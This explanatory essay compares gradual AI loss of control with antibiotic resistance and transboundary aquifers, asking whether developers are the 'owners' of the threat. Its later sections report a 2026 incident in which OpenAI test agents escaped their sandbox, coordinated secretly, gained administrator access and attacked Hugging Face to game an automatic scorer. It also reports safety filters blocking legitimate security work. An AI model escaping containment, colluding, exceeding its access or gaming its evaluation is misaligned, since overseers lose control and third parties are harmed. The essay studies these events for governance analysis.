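# Do AI developers give gradual loss of control an owner that antibiotic resistance and shared aquifers lack?

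## What an ownerless threat is, and what losing control of AI gradually would mean

Some dangers build up over years, cross borders and do their damage far from where they began. Examples include bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill and underground water reserves that several countries pump faster than rain refills them. Dangers like these often persist because dealing with them is nobody's job. Some AI researchers describe a similar danger, in which people could gradually lose control over their economies, governments and cultures as AI systems take over the work that people now do in them.

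An ownerless threat is one that no person or body both has a duty to deal with and has to answer for. An identifiable company trained each AI model and could be sued, whereas a resistant microbe has no maker. Whether that makes gradual loss of control less of an ownerless threat depends on what "owner" means and on what exactly people would be losing.

### Creeping crises and who takes charge of them

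The closest academic concept to an ownerless threat is the "creeping crisis", from research on crisis management. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define it as a threat to a society's widely shared values, or to the systems that keep it alive, that develops over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, political and public attention comes and goes, and authorities respond only partly or too weakly. Antibiotic resistance is one of their examples. Overprescription builds up resistance over many years, and superbugs appear sporadically in hospitals. They exclude chronic problems such as poverty, because a creeping crisis is new and uncertain and could still alarm an entire society.

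Many creeping crises are also transboundary. Boin (2009), in *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management*, used the word for crises that cross geographical boundaries, functional ones (from banks to car makers, say) and boundaries in time, since they have no clear start or finish. SARS spread from southern China to at least 37 countries. It killed fewer than a thousand people, yet it hurt the travel industry and forced the Chinese authorities to revamp their crisis management. Boin argued that when a crisis spreads like this, it easily becomes unclear who "owns" it and must deal with it, and a power vacuum follows.

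In this literature, owning a threat means taking charge of it. Boin and colleagues list what determines the "administrative and political ownership" of a creeping crisis, meaning which authorities take it on, as an open research question. They give an organisational reason why often none do. Regulators and other risk professionals monitor dangers that everyone already agrees on, while crisis professionals respond once something has gone wrong. A creeping crisis is neither an agreed risk nor a full emergency, so it belongs clearly to neither group. Politicians have their own reason not to take it on, since recognising the problem makes them responsible for it and leads people to ask why they did not act sooner. For a later book, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), the same three researchers asked the writers of eight case studies who, if anyone, had taken ownership. In many of the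 cases, national officials had regarded the threat as external and outside their mandate.

None of this concerns who made the threat, so a threat with a known maker can still qualify. The 2020 list includes the build-up of personal data in the hands of companies and governments, along with antibiotic resistance. The 2021 book has a chapter on the earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen, in the Netherlands, which the Dutch government was slow to recognise, partly because it earned money from gas sales. This research was not designed to test whether a threat is easier to deal with when its maker is known.

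### Four senses of "owner"

The word "owner" has too many meanings here, so it helps to separate them. The division below is a working tool, not an established doctrine. For example, a factory's storage tank might leak solvent into a river.

- The originator is whoever made the thing that causes the harm. Here it is the company that installed the tank and filled it.
- The controller is whoever can still change or stop it. That is the same company, whose staff can close a valve and drain the tank.
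- The mandate-holder is whoever has the official duty to deal with the total problem, which is the state of the river and not only this one leak. Typically this is an environmental agency.
- The answerable party is whoever others can force to pay, explain or change course. A court can order the company to pay for the clean-up, and a legislature can summon the head of the agency.

All four roles are filled in this case, three of them by the company, so nobody would call a leaking tank ownerless. But the roles can also be split between different parties or left unfilled. If the company has sold the site, the originator is no longer the controller. If it has gone bankrupt, there may be nobody left to pay. If the river crosses a border, each country's agency is responsible only for its own side, and no one is responsible for the whole river.

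A threat is ownerless because of gaps in who has a mandate to deal with it and who must answer for it. Having an originator does not automatically fill those gaps, but it gives a court someone it could order to pay for the harm, or a legislature someone it could give the duty to. AI models clearly have originators, but it is much less clear that those originators can fill the other roles for gradual loss of control.

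### How people could lose control without a takeover

Discussions of AI catastrophe have mostly dealt with deliberate misuse and with sudden takeover, in which a very capable system with its own goals outmanoeuvres people before they can respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues from six claims that catastrophe could also happen without a jump in capability or an AI system scheming for power.

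Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. They argue that people keep these systems in line in two ways. People influence them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought and so have to keep people at least functioning. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it absent. If AI does the work instead, they argue, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. They also argue that trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when economic power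 buys policy that brings more economic power. In their account, if all the systems drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

Gradual loss of control is easiest to follow in the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payment for labour takes around 60%. Most people have money to spend because someone pays them to work. If AI replaces that work, then without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, workers lose that income and much of their say over what the economy produces. Governments have also needed their people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and this need helped to bring about public schooling and wider political rights. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its people. Ideas have always needed people to hold and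 spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with them. That limit would no longer apply once AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves. Competition would push firms and governments to keep replacing people with AI even if none of them wanted the eventual result.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay wealthy, perhaps wealthier than ever, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice because the economy would still be growing strongly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about politics, that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared.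 A parliament, for example, might keep voting even though its votes decided little. The paper counts the loss as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

Gradual loss of control means that human influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks step by step as AI takes over their functions, until people cannot regain it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a sudden loss of control as one in which a single AI agent causes the catastrophe fairly directly. In a gradual loss of control, many agents contribute, nobody intends the result, and the effects feed back on one another. Chin compares the sudden kind to the Chilean coup of 1973 and the gradual kind to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within half an hour after a large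 sell order set off automated trading. The Flash Crash is a loose comparison, because the market recovered and a society that had lost control in the sense above would not. It fits the build-up better than the outcome, since the shift to automated high-speed trading had taken years even though the crash took minutes.

In Chin's analysis, the main remedies for a sudden takeover lie with developers, because a company can halt work on a model that is approaching dangerous abilities. In the gradual case, the hazard is AI that is good at many things, which most people want. Chin therefore places much of the remedy after development, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. Boin and colleagues found the same obstacle in creeping crises generally, where a society may recognise the danger and decide to live with it because people value what produces it, such as cheap antibiotics.

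### What the existing definitions cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, has the closest thing to an official definition of loss of control. It describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A footnote limits the chapter to "active" loss of control, though the definition's wording could also cover the gradual kind. The footnote sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions.

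The glossary defines passive loss of control, and a separate section on human autonomy covers part of it. That section is largely about individuals. It cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after some months of working with it. This is evidence of over-reliance, but clinicians losing some skill falls far short of a society losing control. The glossary's definition is also narrower than the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers wages, tax revenue and the spread of ideas as well as reliance.

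Much of the field has the same gap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions and finds that they frequently concern losing control of the AI itself, which it distinguishes from losing the ability to shape the world in ways that people want. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people could lose control without any AI system gaining it. The company safety policies it describes mostly use the narrower meaning. xAI measures tendencies such as deception, and Google DeepMind considers models that could undermine human control. To the extent that developers have accepted a duty here, it covers how their own models behave. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, because people could end up without influence even if every system did what its designers intended.

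It is uncertain how likely the gradual scenario is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the version by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. That assumption has held so far. For the scenario to happen, AI would also have to displace people, not just assist them, and the early evidence on displacement is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment, and others that found falling employment among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

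Displacement may also begin less visibly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams are more efficient but their output drifts from the values that people working alone would have expressed, important work could stop reflecting human values while people are still nominally doing it.

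Gradual loss of control fits most of the definition of a creeping crisis. It would threaten systems that people depend on, and it would develop over years and in many countries at once. As for the response, Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. It is doubtful whether there have been precursor events. Fading clinical skills and fewer jobs for junior staff could be precursors, but they could equally be the ordinary difficulties of adopting a new technology.

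### Who is who in the AI supply chain

Here, a developer is a company that trains an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the word more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. A deployer is a person or organisation that builds a model into a product or puts it into use, such as a bank whose chatbot answers customers. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, who can therefore monitor its use and change or withdraw access. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, copy and alter. These parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

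The developer is the originator of both hosted and open-weight models. It usually remains a controller of a hosted model too, but much of the control over an open-weight model passes to whoever has a copy.

Two legal instruments, liability and licensing, could tie developers to more of the roles. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it makes someone answerable, normally after the damage has happened. Licensing requires official permission to start or continue an activity, and the authority can attach conditions to that permission or revoke it. A licensing authority can act before any harm occurs, but only on the activity it licenses. Licensing the training of models would not put a body in charge of what happened to wages, tax revenue or public debate once millions of people and firms were using the models.

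## How far antibiotic resistance and shared aquifers really lack an owner

Although no company makes bacteria mutate and nobody put the water under the Sahara, people decide how many antibiotics to use and how much water to pump, and official records often identify them. This weakens the claim that AI is different because it has known makers, since that claim depends on older ownerless threats having nobody behind them.

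### How small uses add up to resistance

Antibiotics spread resistance mainly by killing the bacteria that lack it. In a large population, a few bacteria may carry a mutation that lets them survive a drug. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, ten of them resistant, and treatment kills all but one in 100,000 of the rest. Around 10,000 ordinary bacteria survive alongside the ten resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from one in 100 million to about one in 1,000. The patient's immune system will probably clear what remains. But the drug also reaches harmless bacteria in the gut and selects for resistance there too, and bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another, even across species. The patient can then carry resistant bacteria into a hospital or onto an aeroplane.

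A single course of antibiotics makes almost no difference to resistance worldwide, but billions of doses do. The person who takes the drug gets nearly all of the benefit and very little of the harm, which falls on future patients. Even a correctly prescribed antibiotic favours the bacteria that survive it, so it is hard to blame resistance on wrongdoing alone.

For a while, new drugs hid the problem. Alina Engström's chapter on resistance in the 2021 book by Boin and colleagues describes how discoveries kept pace with resistant bacteria between 1940 and 1960. Companies then moved to more profitable medicines, and nobody discovered a new class of antibacterial drug between 1987 and 2011. Meanwhile, resistance spread internationally. The first known carrier of one gene that protects bacteria against carbapenems, which are antibiotics of last resort, was a patient in India in 2007. The gene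 was found in surface water in Indian cities in 2010 and in other parts of the world less than three years later. Researchers have also found it in the High Arctic.

Deaths from antibiotic resistance can be counted narrowly, as people who would have lived if the same infection had been treatable, or broadly, as everyone who died with a resistant infection playing a part. A study in *The Lancet* involving IHME, a health statistics institute at the University of Washington, used both counts. On the narrow count, resistance killed more than a million people every year from 1990 to 2021, and the study forecasts 1.91 million deaths in 2050. On the broad count, it forecasts a rise from 4.71 million deaths in 2021 to 8.22 million in 2050. Even the broad forecast is below the 10 million deaths a year by 2050 that a British government review predicted a decade ago, a figure people still quote.

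More recent evidence suggests that the problem is getting worse. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports on two studies from the summer of 2026. One covered more than 100,000 people and found that resistance was rising steeply among children with common infections in poor settings. The other found persistent overuse of antibiotics in 72% of the countries and territories that had data.

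But overuse explains only part of the death toll. Laxminarayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Lancet* that many patients whose deaths are associated with resistance never got the right antibiotic, because of a wrong diagnosis, a shortage or the price. Others received substandard or fake drugs. So even a body with complete control over unnecessary prescriptions could not prevent all of these deaths. It would also need to get the right drugs to people who cannot obtain them now.

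### The contributors have names

Many of those who contribute to antibiotic resistance can be named. A company generally needs a product licence to sell an antibiotic, so regulators know which companies sell which drugs. Doctors have registration numbers, and their prescriptions are recorded in countries that enforce prescription rules. Farms have owners and often vets. Engström describes farmers giving livestock antibiotics to speed growth and prevent infections, partly because consumers want cheap meat.

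Drug factories are another source. In 2007, Joakim Larsson and colleagues tested the outflow from a treatment plant at Patancheru, near Hyderabad in India, which received waste from about 90 drug manufacturers. They found the antibiotic ciprofloxacin at up to 31 milligrams per litre, more than a thousand times the level that is toxic to some bacteria. A regulator could visit every one of those factories. But even with the pollution coming out of one pipe, it would be difficult to work out which factory's waste had bred a particular resistant strain.

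None of these contributors is responsible for resistance as a whole. A drug company can be one of many that make the same old antibiotic, and it does not decide who takes it. A doctor's main duty is to the patient being treated, who may need the drug. A farmer who gives up antibiotics has higher costs than a competitor who does not, and still faces the resistance that other farms produce. Each can be at fault for their own conduct, and a medical board or an environmental regulator can sometimes punish them for it, but that does not make anyone answerable for millions of deaths.

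People do take charge of individual outbreaks. In 2006 a resistant strain of *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that causes serious hospital infections, spread through Israel's health system. The health ministry had no system for detecting it or stepping in, so a group of infection specialists began meeting regularly to share data and discuss what to do. Engström worries that attention to such outbreaks leads people to look for the owner of one event, and that once staff have contained it, attention fades while the causes remain. Newspapers also disagree about whom to blame. She cites research that found British coverage full of conflict over whether doctors, patients or industry were responsible, while North American papers mostly pointed to governments and drug companies.

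### Who is in charge of the total

National governments come closest to holding a mandate over antibiotic resistance. The UK government has written three five-year action plans and spent over £560 million on the problem between 2020–21 and 2023–24. In *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts credited the government with reducing antibiotic use in animals but found very little progress on resistant infections in people. The committee also criticised the 2024–29 plan for setting less ambitious targets than the previous one.

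At the national level, the UK has both a body responsible for antibiotic resistance and a way to hold it accountable, since a parliamentary committee can question officials in public and publish its findings. This arrangement did not guarantee success, and it covers only one country. The committee listed frequent overseas travel among the likely influences on British resistance levels. A country can control its own prescriptions and still import resistant bacteria. United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* presents resistance as a collective action problem that no country can solve alone.

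Many global bodies share responsibility for antimicrobial resistance (AMR), which includes antibiotic resistance as well as resistance in viruses, fungi and parasites. The main ones are the World Health Organization (WHO), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the World Organisation for Animal Health. According to ReAct's *Shaping the future of AMR evidence-based action*, a Global Leaders Group began advising and campaigning in 2020, the four agencies started working together formally in 2022, and a partnership platform for governments, companies and civil society followed in 2023. None of these bodies can order a government to restrict antibiotics, or penalise one that does not.

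In September 2024, governments at the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration that aimed to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% from 2019 levels by 2030. The target is global and not legally binding, and governments did not divide it into national shares, so no single government can be blamed for missing it. They also wanted at least 60% of countries to have funded national plans by 2030. Fletcher, citing a draft agreement for the follow-up meeting of ministers due to open in Abuja on 6 December 2026, reports that only about 10% of national plans have adequate funding. Fletcher also describes budget cuts and uncertainty over leadership at the UN institutions meant to lead the response.

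The declaration also asked the four agencies to set up an Independent Panel on Evidence for Action. *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*, from the agencies' Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR, traces the proposal to a 2019 report to the UN Secretary-General. The panel was due to begin work by the end of 2025, but the agencies were still consulting governments on its design, and they published a *Summary report of the IPEA UN Member States consultation* (2026) in March. In November 2026, Global Strategy Lab still expected the agencies to set up the panel "later this year" (*Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!*, 2026). By then, seven years after the 2019 report, the agencies had drafted the panel's terms of reference, rules for choosing members and conflict of interest policy.

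Even if the panel worked perfectly, it would not be a mandate-holder, because its stated purpose is to give governments reliable evidence for their policies and spending. GARDP's *Why the IPEA matters now*, a brief from a group of health organisations and researchers who support the panel, also calls for an independent source of clear and timely advice. The agencies' 2025 draft put a committee of 30 experts in charge of the panel's decisions. Global Strategy Lab (2025) noted that this was simpler than an earlier version but gave governments less direct involvement. Independence should make the panel's findings more credible, but it gives the experts no power over what governments do with them.

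### Owned wells and unowned basins

An aquifer is a layer of rock, sand or gravel that holds water underground. Pumping lowers the water level, so all its users have to lift water from further down, and shallow wells can run dry. Each user bears only a fraction of the harm from their own pumping.

In a simplified case, 100 identical farms share an aquifer. One farm can earn an extra €50 by pumping more water, after paying for its own electricity at the current water level. The extra pumping lowers the water level and adds €200 to the farms' combined future costs. The farm bears only €2 of this, so it gains €48. But if all 100 farms pump more, each earns €50 and bears €200 in added costs, a net loss of €150. A farm that holds back while the other 99 pump more loses €198, because it shares the added costs but earns nothing extra. With *n* equal users, each has a reason to keep pumping until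 the last cubic metre is worth only 1/*n* of the cost it imposes on the whole group.

In real aquifers, the water level usually drops most around the well being pumped, so a large user may bear much more than an equal share of the decline. This gives users some reason to conserve water where it moves slowly through the rock. Aquifers that cross a border are harder to manage, because a government that restricts its own farmers may leave more water for farmers in the neighbouring country.

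The users of a shared aquifer are often easy to identify. The Hueco Bolson aquifer lies under parts of Texas, New Mexico and the Mexican state of Chihuahua, and both El Paso and Ciudad Juárez draw on it. In Texas, groundwater belongs to the owner of the land above, who can generally pump it without compensating a neighbour whose well runs dry. New Mexico requires a permit from a state official. In Mexico, groundwater belongs to the nation, and users need a federal concession. The land and wells have owners under all three systems, but no binding treaty divides the aquifer between the two countries, and no joint authority can limit total pumping.

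Most shared aquifers have no agreement of their own. The International Groundwater Resources Assessment Centre, a UN-backed body in the Netherlands, listed 468 transboundary aquifers on its 2021 world map. About five to ten have their own agreement, depending on whether one counts memoranda and data-sharing deals as well as treaties. River treaties, European Union law and general water conventions cover some of the others, but they usually don't create a body to manage a particular aquifer.

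Even an agreement written for a specific aquifer may do little. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay signed one for the Guarani aquifer in 2010, and it took ten years to come into force. It commits them to cooperate and provides for a joint commission, but each country keeps sovereignty over its part. The 2015 agreement between Jordan and Saudi Arabia on the Disi aquifer goes further in one respect, because it commits them to stop pumping in a strip along their border.

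The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, made the main attempt at general rules in 2008, when it completed 19 draft articles on transboundary aquifers. The articles would require countries to use a shared aquifer equitably and reasonably, avoid causing significant harm to one another, exchange data and draw up management plans. They encourage joint institutions but do not create any. The General Assembly took note of the articles that December and has returned to them several times since. In 2022 it again commended them to governments as guidance, but it had not turned them into a treaty.

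The draft articles also say that each country has sovereignty over the part of the aquifer within its territory. Stephen McCaffrey, a water lawyer who had led the Commission's earlier work on rivers, criticised this wording. The water moves across the border, and a country that thinks of its share as its own property may feel less obliged to limit its pumping. The counterargument is that governments are unlikely to accept rules that seem to give other countries rights over what lies under their land.

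The aquifer under Geneva shows that someone can be made responsible for shared groundwater. Heavy pumping had lowered the water by several metres when the canton of Geneva and the French department of Haute-Savoie reached an agreement in 1978. The canton built a plant that refills the aquifer with water from the river Arve. The agreement limits how much the French side can pump, requires meters on the wells and makes French users help pay for the plant. A joint commission proposes a plan for using the aquifer each year. The two sides renewed the arrangement in 2007 for another 30 years. It helped that the aquifer was small, that there were only two sides, and that both could see the water falling. Knowing who was pumping also helped, but only because the agreement gave someone the job of adding up the water pumped and charging for it.

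### The two cases against the four senses

| Sense of "owner" | Antibiotic resistance | Shared aquifers |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | Many known contributors, but nobody designs the resistant strains | Many known pumpers |
| Controller | Contributors control their own use; nobody can recall a strain that has spread | Pumpers control their own wells, and governments can restrict them on their own side |
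| Mandate-holder for the total | Governments for their own countries; nobody for the world | Usually nobody, with exceptions such as Geneva |
| Answerable party for the total | Nobody, though some contributors answer for their own conduct | Usually nobody, though some pumpers answer for breaking permit rules |

Both threats have identifiable contributors, most of whom can change what they do. The main things missing are someone with a duty to deal with their combined effect and someone who has to answer for it. This weakens the claim that AI is different because we know who makes it. We also know who makes antibiotics and who owns the wells, but that has not given either threat an owner.

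The best reply is that developers design their models, whereas nobody designs a resistance gene. A developer chooses the training data, decides which behaviour to reward, tests the result and decides whether to release it. There are also far fewer companies training the most capable models than doctors prescribing antibiotics or farmers pumping water. It is reasonable to expect more from a handful of companies that make deliberate choices than from millions of people who each add a little to a natural process.

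I think this reply is strong when the harm comes from how a model behaves, for example if it deceives its users, because the model is then like a resistant strain that somebody built on purpose. It is weaker for gradual loss of control as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, because people could lose influence even if every model worked as intended. The better comparison there is with the antibiotic itself, a useful product that a known company develops, tests and sells, and whose wider damage comes from how much it is used. Designing antibiotics has not made drug companies the owners of resistance. The comparison is imperfect for hosted models, because their developers can monitor use and withdraw access, while a drug company cannot watch people take its pills or stop the pills from working after it has sold them.

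## The argument that AI developers are the owners

Being able to switch off a hosted model is only one reason for treating developers as the owners of what their models do. The full argument has five premises:

1. Few companies build the most capable models.
2. These companies make the design choices and hold the test results.
3. They can watch, change or withdraw a hosted model.
4. They foresee the danger and say so publicly.
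5. They profit from the models and can pay for harm.

Developers are already originators and, for hosted models, controllers. Their foresight and money are reasons to make them answerable as well. But none of these premises establishes who has a mandate to deal with the whole problem of gradual loss of control. At most, they show that governments would be justified in giving developers that responsibility, not that any government has done so.

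### Few companies, and what they know

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* clearly states the first two premises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, drafted it in July 2026 as a model bill, a template that US states can adopt. According to its findings, a small number of developers control the most powerful models and are in the best position to prevent harm, because they have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. These findings are claims by people who want states to pass the bill, but it would be hard to argue that an outsider knows more about a model than the company that trained it.

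The number of companies at the frontier matters less if people can lose control through weaker models. A firm that replaces its invoice clerks needs only a model that can handle invoices, and many more companies can supply one.

Something similar happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, when its staff were investigating a cyberattack in July 2026. They first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Rules for the few companies at the frontier could fail to cover many of the models that end up replacing people.

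The second premise is that developers know more about their models than their customers do. A bank that builds a model into a chatbot, for example, usually knows little about how the developer trained and tested it. The Future of Life Institute adds that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto customers like the bank, who have limited ability to test the model or avoid harm. These limits are a good reason to hold the developer responsible if the model deceives people or gives them dangerous advice.

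But gradual loss of control depends on what people do with a model, and no test before release can show how many employers will stop hiring junior staff, or how much income tax a government will lose as a result. Employers and tax authorities are more likely to have that information. Developers can see from a hosted model's usage records what kinds of work their own customers are handing over to it, but not what their competitors' customers are doing.

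### Control, foresight and money

The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators are an example of the control described in the third premise. A developer can also cut off a customer altogether.

But customers can also leave. Hugging Face had another model working on its own computers soon after the first ones refused. If a developer cut off customers because it decided they were replacing too many people, many of them could find another supplier. The developer would lose the revenue without slowing the overall shift very much, because it controls only its own model, as a farmer controls only one well in a shared aquifer.

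The evidence of foresight comes from the companies themselves. Four nonprofits collected many of their warnings in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five developers. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper from the same year described harms that could permanently destroy humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has listed keeping human control over superintelligence among his concerns. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that some chief executives have also said they support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up.

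Most of these warnings are about sudden disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that nobody can stop. A company can foresee such disasters without foreseeing that a parliament's votes will come to decide very little. Some warnings come closer to the gradual case, such as Amodei's statement to Axios in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But that was a forecast about AI in general, including competitors' models and the decisions of millions of employers. Any government could read it too, so foresight alone does not single out the developer as the owner. Using public warnings as evidence against the companies that give them also gives those companies a reason to stop warning.

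The financial figures appear to support the fifth premise. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic's share offering of 19 November 2026 came to about $81 billion and that the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A company of that size could pay for a great many accidents, whereas no farmer who overuses antibiotics could pay for a noticeable share of the deaths from resistance.

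Anthropic might still be unable to pay for the worst harms. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow nonprofit plaintiffs point to a document that Anthropic filed nine days before its shares began trading. By their summary, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's market value would not help much either, because it depends on what investors expect the company to earn and would probably collapse after a catastrophe that the company had caused.

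AI developers may have plenty of money to compensate people for gradual loss of control, but nobody has worked out what a lost share of political or economic influence is worth, or who should receive the payment. Their wealth may therefore be a better argument for taxing them than for suing them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The cyberattack that Hugging Face was investigating turned out to come from OpenAI. The case is the best evidence so far for treating a developer as an owner, because OpenAI had built the models involved, was running them at the time, held the records and could shut them down.

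OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at hacking. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. Both ran as AI agents, able to use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards that its customers get to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The agents escaped and got into Hugging Face's systems using login details that other people had left exposed on the internet.

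The main dates come from the two companies' own accounts:

- 8 July 2026: agents reach the public internet.
- 11–13 July: they break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model is behind it.
- 19 July: an alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to investigate.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
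- 21 July: OpenAI accepts publicly that its models did it.

The public therefore knew which company was responsible eight days after the attack ended and five days after the victim announced it. That is much faster than tracing a resistant strain of bacteria to one factory or farm, but it depended heavily on OpenAI's help. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not say whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. Its investigators did have a clue, the name of an OpenAI server in their records, and the two companies compared their findings. An attacker running an open-weight model on rented computers would have had no reason to help.

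OpenAI also showed that it could withdraw a model. It wrote in its technical report that by 23 July it had shut down nearly all work involving the prototype's family of models and locked down their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. But OpenAI did not use this power in time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in the same type of test. Staff investigated, found that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI took that service offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator-level access to it. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before agents got onto the internet again.

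OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had been communicating with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, so they looked for ways to get a passing score by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still described the agents as trying to find the answers.

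Each of the 700 agents did only part of the attack, but OpenAI ran them all, so nobody has to work out how much each one contributed. Having one company behind all the contributions makes it much simpler to decide who should answer for them than at Patancheru, where no single company was behind the drug factories.

The investigation also supports the second premise. Wijk and colleagues relied on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, which only OpenAI could provide. OpenAI chose the period the records covered, limited how much of the agents' reasoning the researchers could quote and had the right to remove non-public information. The researchers wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the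 agreement did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left the exact instructions it had given the agents out of its own report. When a developer has nearly all the evidence, outsiders can check its account only if the developer cooperates or a court compels it to.

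This was close to the easiest possible case for the argument. It was a sudden event with a start and an end, and the victim noticed it within days. It happened in OpenAI's own test, so there was no deployer to share the blame, and the agents were doing something OpenAI did not want. Gradual loss of control could lack all of these features. If an accounting firm uses a hosted model to do its trainees' work, the firm gets the work it paid for and the model behaves as its developer intended, so there is no alert to investigate or break-in to announce. The incident is good evidence that people can trace a sudden harm to a developer, but it is little evidence that they can do the same for harm that accumulates through ordinary use.

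### California's suit against OpenAI

Officials could question OpenAI because it was an identifiable company. A group of state attorneys general demanded answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of that month. On 16 November 2026, four months after the attack, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

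One of the state's two legal claims is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which roughly means interfering with rights shared by the whole community. The other is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Both rest on the idea that OpenAI should have seen this coming. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it ran such tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing,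 but the state says it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Xinhua lists what California is asking for:

- court orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

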